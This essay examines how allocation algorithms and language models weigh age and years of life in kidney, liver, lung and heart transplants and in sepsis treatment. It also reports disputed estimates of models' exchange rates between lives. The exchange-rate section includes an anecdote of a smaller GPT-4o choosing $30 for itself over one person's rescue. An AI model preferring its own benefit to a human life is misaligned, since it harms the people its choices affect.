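| 14 pairs | Age (18, 32, 55 or 90); drinks a day (0, 1 or 2); number of dependants (0, 1 or 2) |
| 28 pairs | Age (30 or 70); one drink a month or five a day; otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission |
| Easy and divisive pairs | Features such as years gained, time on the waiting list, obesity, child dependants, serious crimes and working hours after the transplant |

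In the first set, nine of the pairs differed in only one feature. The models generally agreed with most people that the kidney should go to the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer, and some other models were inconsistent. GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependants when nothing else differed, but departed from people's choices when the patients also differed in age and drinking.

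The second set showed how the models weighed one feature against another. Each of 289 people compared all 28 pairs of eight possible patients. The models and the people agreed on the best two and the worst two. In ranking the middle four, people usually gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many of the models gave more weight to drinking.

Some models chose by a single feature. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. They would give the kidney to a 30-year-old with a history of cancer who had five drinks a day rather than to a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drank. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, even if that patient was 70 with a history of cancer and the other was 30 and otherwise healthy. People compromised more, and sometimes chose the older patient when the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. A model that always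 puts one feature first has no exchange rate between features, because no improvement in the others can make up for a disadvantage in that one.

The third set used pairs that earlier research had found easy or divisive. In the easy pairs, where one patient was better off on every feature, more than 90% of people typically agreed, and so did the models. In several of the divisive pairs, most models chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less to obesity and time already spent on the waiting list. The models also tended to penalize patients for serious crimes regardless of their children or drinking, whereas people weighed these factors against each other.

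The extra weight these models gave to years gained is the result most relevant to an instruction to save lives. They came closer than the public to maximising years, although nobody had told them to. A hospital that asked one of them to "choose fairly" could have received an answer closer to a QALY ranking than what its own patients would have chosen.

### Models that hardly ever tossed a coin

Answers varied much more among people than across repeated runs of the same model. Across the 14 pairs, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority choice. Dickerson and colleagues asked each model the same questions 60 times, and between 0.2% and 6.2% of each model's answers went against its own majority choice.

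This comparison is a little unfair, because one person who answered the same question 60 times would probably be consistent too. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would use one model repeatedly, so patients would face the spread of that model's answers. They are right about the consequence for patients, whatever the spread reveals about the model. If 17% of doctors would favour the older patient in some pair, older patients sometimes get the kidney, but they might never get it if every hospital relied on the same model.

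Consistency means that patients in the same position don't get different treatment because they saw different doctors. But it is hard to defend when the arguments are nearly balanced, and a coin toss would give both patients a chance. So the researchers repeated the first set with a third option, to flip a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, while the models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people did.

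The researchers then replaced the coin flip with other ways to avoid choosing: saying that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that more information is needed. The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still seldom avoided a choice.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, partly changed this. Dickerson and colleagues used data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. They trained four small open models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other ten. Before fine-tuning, and without a coin option, the models predicted 54% to 58% of the decisions correctly, barely better than guessing. After it, they predicted 69% to 77%. A simple decision tree, a standard statistical method, did as well as the best fine-tuned model.

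The fine-tuned models also began to choose the coin, but they did not learn which cases people find difficult. More than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had tossed a coin.

Models can also differ widely from one another. In *Alignment of Large Language Models in Solving Medical Ethical Dilemmas*, Sorin, Glicksberg and colleagues gave 14 earlier models five dilemmas, ten times each. Each dilemma set the best overall outcome against a moral rule, such as not harming one patient to help others. The share of answers that favoured the best outcome ranged from 20% for some models to 80% for another. None of the dilemmas tested age or years of life, but a hospital that switched models could change the ethical advice it gets without meaning to.

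### Exchange rates between lives in language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) estimated exchange rates between lives from a model's answers to many paired choices. A typical question was whether the model would prefer a world in which 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness or one in which 500 Muslims are. The paper reported that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

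A critic reran the experiment with the released code and changed only the question, which had not mentioned what would happen to the other group. The new version stated that if the 600 Christians were saved, the 500 Muslims would die, and vice versa. With this change, GPT-4o's exchange rates shrank considerably.

| Exchange rate | Original question | With the deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
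| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The critic thought the model might have taken the original question to be about which news it would rather hear. In one test, a smaller version of GPT-4o usually chose receiving $30 over the rescue of one person, and explained that the money would benefit it directly. When the question made clear that the person would otherwise die, it almost always chose the rescue.

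Mazeika replied that he could not reproduce the $30 result, and that the team had deliberately asked about states of the world rather than a choice between two rescues. He accepted that the models don't have one set of values across all contexts. He also reported that the exchange rates moved much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering.

This reply maintains that the experiment measures something, but it concedes that the published rates do not measure how a model would choose between rescues. That limit matters most for medicine, because a hospital deciding whom to treat is choosing between rescues. The order of the groups is better supported than the size of the gaps, since Japanese lives still ranked above American ones, and atheist lives above Christian ones, after the critic's change. The same caution applies to any exchange rate between ages that comes from testing a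 model with a single wording.

Surveys of people have this problem too. Cropper and colleagues also asked people to choose between saving lives today and saving more lives in the future. Among participants who always chose today, between 23% and 31%, depending on the survey, said they did so because technology would provide other ways to save the people in the future. The researchers meant to ask how much a future life matters, but these participants' answers depended partly on whether they thought the future victims would really die.

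### What can this evidence justify?

Majority support does not make a rule right. Participants in the 12-country survey gave extra weight to people with jobs, but an objective that did the same would rank carers, unemployed people and many disabled people below people with jobs. Visitors to the Moral Machine site favoured women over men and people of higher status over those of lower status. Bigman and Gray point out that a forced choice between black and white people might reveal a racial bias, but this would not show that people want racist cars. A developer who accepts the public's preference for the young but rejects its preference for workers needs a reason other than public support for treating the two differently.

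Departing from public opinion also needs a reason. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by age, which conflicts with the public's strong preference for sparing children. Awad and colleagues think policymakers are free to disagree with the public on this, but that those who give children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash the first time a car kills a child to save an adult.

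The WHO dropped age weights because it had decided that the DALY should measure only lost health. People can dispute that reason, but they know what it is. Nobody at Google or Meta seems to have decided that drinking habits should always outweigh age when choosing who gets a kidney. An unexplained departure like that needs correcting or justifying before anyone relies on the model, even if it turns out to be defensible.

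Surveys can also test philosophers' claims about what people think. For example, if most people turned out not to share the social priorities that Murray appealed to, his defence of age weights would be weaker, though it would not necessarily fail.

Agreement between a model and the public adds much less. A language model learns from text that people wrote, so its preference for younger patients may only repeat theirs. This is even clearer with the kidney models, which after fine-tuning chose lighter drinkers more often because the 132 people in the data did. Those people gave no reasons why a heavy drinker deserves a lower place on the list, and the models cannot supply those reasons for them.

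## What happened when medical algorithms were told to maximise survival?

Since March 2018, a program much simpler than the language models in those experiments has ranked real patients for liver transplants in the United Kingdom. The program favoured older patients, even though its designers wanted to get as much life as possible out of scarce livers, which should favour the young. The main reason is that it counts survival for only five years.

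### How the United Kingdom ranks liver patients

Before 2018, livers went to regional transplant centres, which chose among their own patients mostly by need. In November 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the national system, asked a working group to recommend a better way to allocate livers. According to the organisation's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day patients joined it, two objectives that can conflict.

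The charity British Liver Trust describes three ways to rank patients for a donor liver. Ranking by need puts the sickest patients first, and ranking by utility puts first those who would live longest after a transplant. Ranking by benefit compares how long each patient would live with the liver and without it. The designers of the UK scheme simulated all three on past patients, counting deaths on the waiting list and years lived, and chose benefit, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*.

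The resulting Transplant Benefit Score is a special case of the general formula for the value of a rescue:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{t=1}^{1826}\big[p(t)-q(t)\big]$$

*p* is the patient's chance of being alive on day *t* with this liver, and *q* is the chance without a transplant. Adding up the daily chances gives the number of days the patient can expect to live, out of the 1,826 in five years. The age weight, health weight and discount factor are all 1. When a liver becomes available, the program calculates a score for every compatible patient, and the highest scorer gets the offer.

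The score covers adults with chronic liver disease or the most common type of liver cancer. In its first two years, the scheme used the score to offer 68% of livers from brain-dead donors. When a donor dies because their heart has stopped, doctors at the nearest transplant centre choose the recipient themselves.

A random draw sends one in ten of the livers that reach the ordinary adult list to a separate queue for "variant syndromes". Some people in that queue have symptoms, such as unbearable itching, that ruin their lives but are unlikely to kill them soon. A score based only on survival would give them very low priority, so the scheme ranks them by waiting time instead.

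### Equally ill, but half the score

Researchers later applied the score to the records of 1,808 patients from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit, covering 2002 to 2023. Patients aged 60 and over were as ill as those aged 25 to 49 by the usual blood-test measures, but their predicted survival was very different.

| Median prediction, in days out of 1,826 | Aged 60 and over | Aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
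| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Survival without one | 263 | 861 |
| Difference between the rows above | 1,336 | 712 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

(The last two rows differ slightly because the median of a difference is not the difference of the medians.)

The older group's advantage comes almost entirely from the second row. Of the 624-day difference between 1,336 and 712, 598 days arise because younger patients survive longer without a transplant, and only 26 because older patients survive slightly longer with one. A 30-year-old with a new liver might live another 40 years and a 65-year-old another 15, but a five-year window credits both with nearly five years.

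The rules for joining the list make this worse. According to the British Liver Trust, everyone on it is expected to live at least five years after a transplant. The score measures survival only over those five years, which doctors already expect patients to survive. It therefore ranks patients mostly by need, with those likely to die soonest without a transplant at the top.

Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer without being ill enough to meet the usual minimum for a transplant, while many younger patients had to be extremely ill to score that high. In November 2023, the *Financial Times* quoted a liver specialist who said that nobody under 45 could score high enough, however ill they were. The Scottish figures support the weaker claim that it was much harder for this age group. Those figures come from a single unit, and the researchers had to fill in part of the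 data with synthetic values.

The health weight of 1 also hurts patients who survive a long time on the list. One patient who waited more than three years told a group of charities, "I wasn't living; I was existing." The score counts such years in full, which lowers a patient's priority. If a day on the waiting list counted as half a day in good health, and a transplant restored full health, the younger group's gain would rise from 712 days to about 1,142, and the older group's from 1,336 to about 1,468. The older patients would still come first, but their lead would shrink by roughly half.

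### Would ten years be enough?

The obvious remedy is a longer horizon, and the length needed depends on survival after year five. The next table keeps the Scottish predictions for the first five years and adds some assumptions. In both age groups, 85% of transplant patients are alive after five years. The survivors in each group then die at a steady rate, living another ten years on average in the older group and 25 in the younger.

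Without a transplant, each group is assumed to die at a constant rate that matches its predicted survival. Almost none of the older patients would then be alive after five years, compared with about 17% of the younger patients, who would live just under three more years on average.

| Horizon | Years gained, aged 60 and over | Years gained, aged 25–49 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 7.0 | 5.4 |
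| 15 years | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 20 years | 10.3 | 11.1 |
| Lifetime | 12.2 | 22.7 |

Over a lifetime, the younger patients gain almost twice as much as the older ones, but they move ahead only at a horizon of about 17 years. Raising the limit from five years to ten would still leave the older group ahead, even if no younger transplant patient died after year five. The older group builds a large lead early, when its untreated patients are dying, and the younger group catches up only after many of the older transplant patients have died too.

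Observed survival gives this some support. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had a transplant with patients who did not, over a much longer period than five years. The gain was 6.43 years at ages 30 to 49 and 6.30 at ages 50 to 69, so the older group no longer gained more. At ages 18 to 29 it was only 4.93 years, because patients of that age lived 7.64 years even without a transplant. These averages count survival only up to a cut-off, so they leave out the later decades in which the youngest patients would gain most.

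A horizon of 17 years or more would create another problem, because nobody has good data for that long a period. Even five-year predictions are unreliable for patients without a transplant. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) explains that few people are still waiting after two years, so the records contain little about what happens after that. Livers had also generally gone to the sickest patients, who therefore left the waiting-list data when they were most likely to die. This made life without a transplant look safer than it was.

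The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to comparable patients who had stayed on the list. For a later update, they also replaced the survival curves with simulated ones based on other registries and clinical judgement, so the 861 days predicted for younger patients probably rest partly on informed guesswork. If the true figure is lower, younger patients have been losing livers to older ones because the forecast was too high as well as because its horizon was short.

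### The warning in 2015

A patient group foresaw the effect of the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, quotes the group's response to the plans. The group objected that a five-year cap would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain, and that the model left out how many more years a young person loses by dying. It also made a fair-innings argument, that younger patients had not yet had the chance to live their lives.

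The designers kept the five-year limit because, they said, five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer follow-up was not. They needed a number they could calculate, and its limit became part of the objective. They do not seem to have decided that life after five years doesn't matter, or that older patients deserved priority.

Narayanan and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between what the designers wanted to predict and what the program does predict, which is called the target variable. They point out that public information about the scheme lists the inputs, such as blood results and the donor's age, but that the target often matters more for fairness. Someone who checked all the inputs for bias could easily miss a problem caused by when the counting stops.

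They suggest collecting better data, or constraining the program so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair. They also consider removing age from the inputs, but like this option less. Equally ill patients of different ages would then score about the same, which would end most of the preference for the old. But the scores still wouldn't count the decades that young patients could gain. And if older patients really do die sooner without a transplant, the program would lose information that helps it prevent deaths.

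### Why cancer seemed to prolong life

A separate fault affected people with liver cancer. The scheme used one set of models for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, each based on a different group of past patients. If cancer was added to a patient's diagnosis and nothing else changed, the predicted survival without a transplant went up, which lowered the patient's score. For most of the scheme's first three years, the program rarely allocated livers to people with cancer.

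Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the past cancer patients had been healthier in other ways. Each model gave sensible results for its own patients, so the fault appeared only when researchers entered the same patient into both.

According to a defence of the scheme cited in a reader's comment under their article, younger people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify a low rank for some cancer patients, but it does not explain why adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient should lengthen their life.

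The scheme's monitors had noticed the shortage of offers to cancer patients by 2019, and a working group formed that November. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the models in October 2022. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital, although this had been a statistically significant predictor of survival. Both changes altered the predictions but kept the five-year limit. Correcting a model's errors makes it better at maximising its objective, but that does not help if the objective leaves out most of what a young patient would gain.

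### Did the scheme save lives?

The algorithm's defenders say it did what it was meant to do. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years. Survival from the day of listing improved, and survival after a transplant did not worsen. The fall in deaths is a serious defence, since some of the people who would otherwise have died on the list were old.

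NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) covers a longer period. The table shows what had happened to adults on the ordinary list a year after they joined.

| Year of joining the list | Died or became too ill | Had a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 to 2016/17 | 10–11% | 65–71% |
| 2018/19 | 6% | 74% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 70% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 61% |
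| 2021/22 to 2023/24 | 8–9% | 59–61% |

Deaths and removals from the waiting list rose during the pandemic but then settled below their old level, even though fewer patients got a liver within a year. A ranking by need should have this effect, because it gives livers to the people who cannot wait and leaves the others on the list for longer. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

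It is hard to tell how much of this the score caused. The scheme also replaced regional offers with a national list, so a very sick patient in one region could now receive a liver from another region. Narayanan and colleagues think this change may explain some of the improvement. Only about 2,400 of the 6,600 transplants in the period came from offers to a named patient on the ordinary adult list.

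None of these results shows that the scheme increased the years of life gained. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* still lists gaining more life-years from each liver as an aim, along with reducing deaths on the waiting list, but a count of deaths can confirm only the reduction in deaths. After 2018, liver allocation shifted from younger to older patients, and the death rate on the list became similar across ages. Someone who counts every life equally could call that a success, while someone who counts years could say that the scheme achieved this by giving up decades of young people's lives.

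The dispute led to a formal review. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for more weight on years gained after year five, for quality of life to count, and for the designers to publish the calculation in a form patients could follow. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their thirties or forties.

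According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the review's draft from September 2025, the draft instead recommended a simpler score based on need, with measures of quality of life added. The draft also advised against using age without adjustment, and proposed an appeals process and a public calculator. The charity welcomed most of this but complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

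A score based on need would at least match what the program mostly does already, but it would mean openly giving up the attempt to maximise years of life. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reports that statisticians were examining the effects of the recommendations in November 2025. A month later the review was complete and moving into implementation, according to Manas (2025) in *Medical Director Bulletin*.

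### How the United States scores kidneys and lungs

In the late 2000s, American officials considered a rule with no five-year limit for allocating kidneys. The proposal, called life years from transplant, compared a patient's whole expected lifetime with a new kidney and without one. It counted a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year with a working transplant.

Under the rule, a 30-year-old who would live 10 years on dialysis or 25 with a kidney that lasted for life would gain 25 − (0.8 × 10) = 17 years. A 65-year-old who would live five years on dialysis or nine with a kidney would gain 9 − (0.8 × 5) = 5 years. The rule would have strongly favoured young patients, as the liver scheme's designers might have expected theirs to do. Opponents objected to this, and officials dropped the proposal. They also dropped a later plan to match most kidneys to recipients within 15 years of the donor's age,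 after federal lawyers warned that it could break the law against age discrimination.

The rules that took effect in December 2014 use expected survival much more sparingly. They give the fifth of patients likely to live longest after a transplant priority for the best fifth of kidneys. Expected survival is estimated from age, time on dialysis, diabetes and any previous transplant. Waiting time matters much more in allocating the other kidneys. Young patients therefore have an advantage for the longest-lasting kidneys, but they don't come first for every kidney.

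A score introduced in 2005 for allocating donor lungs ignored survival beyond one year. It took the number of days a patient could expect to live in the first year after a transplant and subtracted twice the number they could expect to live in the next year without one. A patient expected to live 330 days with a transplant and 100 without scored 330 − 200 = 130 before rescaling. A patient with 350 and 300 days scored 350 − 600 = −250. The doubling gave urgency more weight than survival after the transplant.

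In March 2023, a new score replaced the Lung Allocation Score in the United States. Of its 100 possible points, 25 depend on a patient's chance of surviving five years after a transplant and 25 on their chance of surviving one year without it. Patients who joined the waiting list before turning 18 get another 20. The remaining 30 cover factors such as blood type, height and the distance the lungs must travel.

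The same five-year horizon has a different effect for lungs than for livers. Far fewer lung recipients survive five years, and older ones tend to do worse, so moving from one year to five gives more weight to survival after the transplant and generally helps younger adults. For livers, five-year survival after a transplant barely differs between age groups, while survival without one differs a lot. A designer therefore can't tell whom a horizon will favour from its length alone. The 20 points for children are much easier to understand and challenge.

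OPTN (2025), the network that sets the American rules, reports that in the new lung system's first two years, transplant rates rose by 31%, deaths on the waiting list fell by 34%, and survival one year after a transplant stayed stable. As in Britain, other things changed too, including a rise in the use of donated lungs. The first patients ranked by expected five-year survival will not reach five years until 2028, so it is too early to say whether the longer horizon has worked.

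### Programs that earn points for survivors

Transplant scores determine who gets treatment. Other programs recommend how to treat an individual patient, and some of them are trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for survival. In reinforcement learning, a program searches for the actions that lead to the highest total reward, by trial and error or, usually in medicine, from records of what doctors have done.

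The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. It received 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not. If *p* is the chance of surviving, the expected reward is

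$$100p-100(1-p)=200p-100$$

so, apart from discounting, the program simply maximised the chance of being alive on day 90. It did discount, by 1% for every four-hour step, which made a reward three days away worth about 83 points. Developers use such discounts to help programs learn, and this one had nothing to do with how much patients value the future.

Each survival counted for 200 points more than a death, whether the patient was 20 or 90. This equal scoring could still matter even though the program was not choosing between patients, because it had to pick one policy for everyone in a group, and a group could contain people of different ages.

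Suppose, with invented numbers, that a higher dose would save four more 80-year-olds, who would each live another six years, but kill two 30-year-olds, who would each have lived another 50. The program would choose the higher dose because it raises the reward by 400 points, even though it gains 24 years of life and loses 100. Age was one of the variables used to form the groups, so such a mix of ages within a group is less likely. A developer who believes that every life counts equally could accept this result, but should know that the reward implies it.

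The reward also doesn't depend on survivors' health at day 90 or on what happens to them afterwards. Sepsis can leave survivors with damaged kidneys or lasting weakness. Suppose one treatment gives an 82% chance of survival and another gives 80%, but survivors have an average health weight of 0.80 after the first and 0.88 after the second. The first earns an average of 64 points and the second 60. Over the following year, though, the first would give each patient treated an average of about 0.66 healthy years and the second 0.70. Many patients would choose the second treatment, but a program maximising this reward would always choose the first.

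More recent work has often used an even earlier end point. In 2025 Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues published a program that learned when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients whose blood pressure stays dangerously low. It recommended starting the drug earlier and in more patients than doctors usually did. Patients whose treatment had matched its advice were less likely to die in hospital. That is encouraging, although the comparison used past records and these patients may have differed in other ways. The number of deaths in hospital also depends partly on when patients are discharged, because someone who goes home and dies a week later counts as a survivor.

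## How should the objective be written?

The liver score's five-year limit came from the data available, not from a judgement about whose years should count. A hospital can avoid setting limits this way by writing down every choice in its objective, with a reason, before anyone builds the program.

Esnaashari and colleagues found that transplant algorithms most often aimed for the best outcome after treatment, while algorithms for disasters and other health care most often put the most vulnerable people first. Either goal may be right, but a designer who copies the usual goal in their field is accepting someone else's answer to a moral question.

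### A specification for one hospital group

Suppose a group of six hospitals wants a program to decide who gets intensive care when there are too few beds. The entries below are one defensible set.

| Choice | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Years of life gained, compared with care on an ordinary ward | A count of deaths averted ignores how long survivors live |
| Horizon | The rest of each patient's life | A five-year limit would hide most of what young patients stand to gain |
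| Age weight | 1 at every age | Counting years already favours the young, and age is a poor guide to who has dependants |
| Health weight | 1 for everyone | A lower weight would rank disabled patients below others who want to live just as much |
| Discount rate | 0% | Nobody can save today's beds for next year |
| Life table | Doctors' forecasts for the first five years, then one national table by age for both sexes | A local table would count a rescue for less where people die young |
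| People counted | Everyone who needs a bed at any of the six hospitals | A patient's chances should not depend on where the ambulance went |
| Ties | An equal draw among all options within 10% of the highest score | Forecasts of decades of life are too rough for finer distinctions |

Some of these entries have drawbacks. A health weight of 1 counts a year of severe pain as much as a year in full health. The group accepts this because the program decides only who survives, and doctors can still use health weights to compare treatments for one patient.

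The life table gives patients of the same age the same credit after year five, even if a disability shortens their lives. Ana would therefore score the same as Ben, although she could expect to live six years and he could expect ten. The program will also overrate some patients who die in year six.

The discount rate is easier to defend here than in a national budget, because planners can put off spending, but the use of a bed tonight can't be saved for later.

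In the invented case of the three rescues, these entries give scores of 24 years for the four 80-year-olds, 50 for the 30-year-old and 54 for the two paralysed patients. Because 50 is within 10% of 54, the program draws lots between the 30-year-old and the paralysed patients. This saves two fewer years of life on average than always choosing the higher score. With a discount rate of 3%, the program would choose the paralysed patients without a draw, by about 37 years to 26, and with a five-year horizon it would choose the 80-year-olds. Since the result depends on specific entries like these, anyone who dislikes it can see which entry to dispute.

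### Who should set the weights?

This specification counts only years of life. Real systems usually have several aims, such as treating urgent patients first and keeping organs from travelling too far, and someone has to weigh them against each other. A public body can set the weights, or researchers can infer them from people's choices between pairs of patients or between results for the whole system.

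*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes how a committee of the American transplant network set the weights for its lung score. Researchers first worked out what weights the old rules implied, which nobody had done before. For lungs from adult donors, distance accounted for 81% of a patient's priority, urgency and expected survival together for 10%, blood type for 5% and age for 4%.

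Next, 196 patients, professionals and members of the public compared the factors in pairs. They gave about 40% of the weight to biological traits that make a patient hard to match. The committee simulated ten sets of weights and chose 15% for those traits. It also extended the period it considered after a transplant from one year to five, partly because participants had complained that one year was too short.

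The committee treated the survey as evidence and made the decision itself, so patients know whom to hold responsible if they object. *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, covers a later change that the network's board made in November 2025 through an emergency procedure. To make hospitals follow the ranking more often, the board raised the weight on keeping lungs near the donor hospital from 10% to 15% and cut every other weight in proportion, so the points for patients under 18 fall from 20 to 18.9. Transplant doctors and patients objected, and some of them pointed out that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change. A public body can choose badly, but opponents of this change could cite the exact numbers they wanted restored.

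In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used pairs of patients instead. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. The researchers asked 100 people which traits should affect priority. Eighty said age should and ten said it should not, though the instructions had used age as an example. Another 289 people then chose between pairs drawn from eight invented patients, and researchers later gave language models the same choices.

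Freedman and colleagues turned these choices into a score *p* for each patient, using a standard model of contests:

$$P(i\text{ chosen over }j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and a 70-year-old with the same health and habits scored 0.07. The model therefore predicts that 93% of people (1/1.07) would choose the younger patient. The scores reflect how many people prefer a patient, not how strongly, so they don't show that people think one 30-year-old is worth 14 70-year-olds. The ratio of the scores would be enormous even if everyone preferred the younger patient only slightly.

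The researchers recognised this and gave the scores a small role. Their program first finds the largest number of transplants possible, then uses the scores only to choose among plans that reach that number. In simulations, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, however, the highest-scoring patients found a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones, and almost all of the effect fell on pairs with hard-to-match blood types. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced ones from 1 to 0.993, in the same order, made very little difference. A rule that only breaks ties can therefore still change many people's chances, but it requires people only to rank patients, not to decide how much more one life should count than another.

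Asking people to choose between two patients doesn't show them how a rule would affect everyone else. *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023) asked 193 people to compare whole policies for allocating critical-care beds. The descriptions gave the years of life saved, the overall survival rate and, for each of six age groups, the chances of getting a bed and of surviving, so participants could see which ages would lose out. However, 78% of participants were under 40 and none was 70 or older, and they could choose only among 25 ready-made policies.

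### Forty questions about donor hearts

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Itai Zilberstein and colleagues build a new policy from such answers. They argue that questions about individual patients confuse means with ends. People should say what they want the system to achieve, and a program should work out which patients to choose. The study described the American heart transplant system by six outcomes:

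- average years of life gained per donor heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from poor areas
- the transplant rate for patients whose blood type or antibodies make them hard to match
- the average distance a heart travels, where less is better

In one question, the first option offered 9.7 years per heart and 53.5% survival on the waiting list. The second offered 10.4 years and 67.4% survival, but only 57.2% of patients from poor areas would get a transplant, compared with 62.6% under the first. Participants could choose either option or say it was too close to call.

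The method assumes that each person judges a system by a linear utility, which is a weighted sum:

$$U=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_6x_6$$

Each *x* is one outcome, rescaled from 0 to 1 with higher values better, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Every answer narrows the range of possible weights. Suppose only two outcomes mattered, and someone would accept a loss of 0.3 on years of life to gain 0.2 on waiting-list survival. Their weight on survival must then be at least 1.5 times their weight on years, so the weight on years is at most 0.4. The next question tests a trade-off near the middle of the remaining range. After up to 30 such questions, the program goes through a list of millions of possible weightings, asks the person for a few more comparisons, and deletes the weightings that the answers rule out.

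Twenty-six people finished, answering 40 questions on average, and another 22 gave up, typically after about eight. The people who finished came from academic communities and more than half had doctorates, so their weights demonstrate the method but aren't a guide to public opinion.

Each participant who finished then answered ten more questions as a test. The learned weights correctly predicted 76% of these answers, or 80% when the ones that were too close to call were excluded. To see whether a more flexible method would do better, Zilberstein and colleagues also gave language models the earlier answers of 13 participants who had explained some of their choices. The weighted sum correctly predicted 82.3% of these participants' 130 test answers and the best language model predicted 79.2%, a difference of four answers.

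The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and looked for a policy that would score well under the average. A program given complete data on the donors and patients in the first three months of 2019 computed the best possible allocation for that period. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the program's choices without information about the future, then tested it in a simulation of the other nine months.

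| Outcome | Average weight | Current US policy | Largest predicted gain first | Optimised policy | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
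| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score relative to the best in hindsight | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Current policy sorts patients into 68 tiers by urgency, blood type and distance. It reached 0.66 of the best possible score, and the optimised policy reached 0.95.

Most of that improvement is possible without the survey. Giving each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in years scores 0.92. The participants' weights added the last 0.03, mainly by raising transplant rates for patients from poor areas and for those who are hard to match.

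The doubling of years gained per heart is also a forecast. A program that maximises predicted gains will tend to pick patients whose gains the forecast overestimates, so the real improvement would probably be smaller. The ratios also depend on where the 0-to-1 scales start. The raw scores were 0.308 for the current policy, 0.441 for the optimised policy and 0.466 for the best in hindsight. If the scales started lower, so that every raw score rose by 0.1, the current and optimised policies' ratios to the best in hindsight would be 0.72 and 0.96 instead of 0.66 and 0.95.

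### What the sum and the average assume

In a linear utility, raising a transplant rate from 20% to 30% is worth as much as raising it from 60% to 70%. Some people might accept losses for patients from poor areas until their rate fell to 50%, and then refuse any more. No set of fixed weights can describe those preferences. The researchers restricted themselves to linear utilities for a practical reason. They prove that if they assumed only that more of a good outcome is never worse, the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

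Averaging the weights maximises participants' average utility, which assumes that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Averaging can also hide disagreement among participants. The average weight on hard-to-match patients was 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.16. Since weights can't be negative, a spread that wide means a few people cared about these patients far more than the rest did.

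The result also depends on how researchers scale each person's weights before averaging them. Suppose one person cares only about years of life, and another cares equally about years and access. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average favours years by 3 to 1. If the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, the average favours years by 2.4 to 1.

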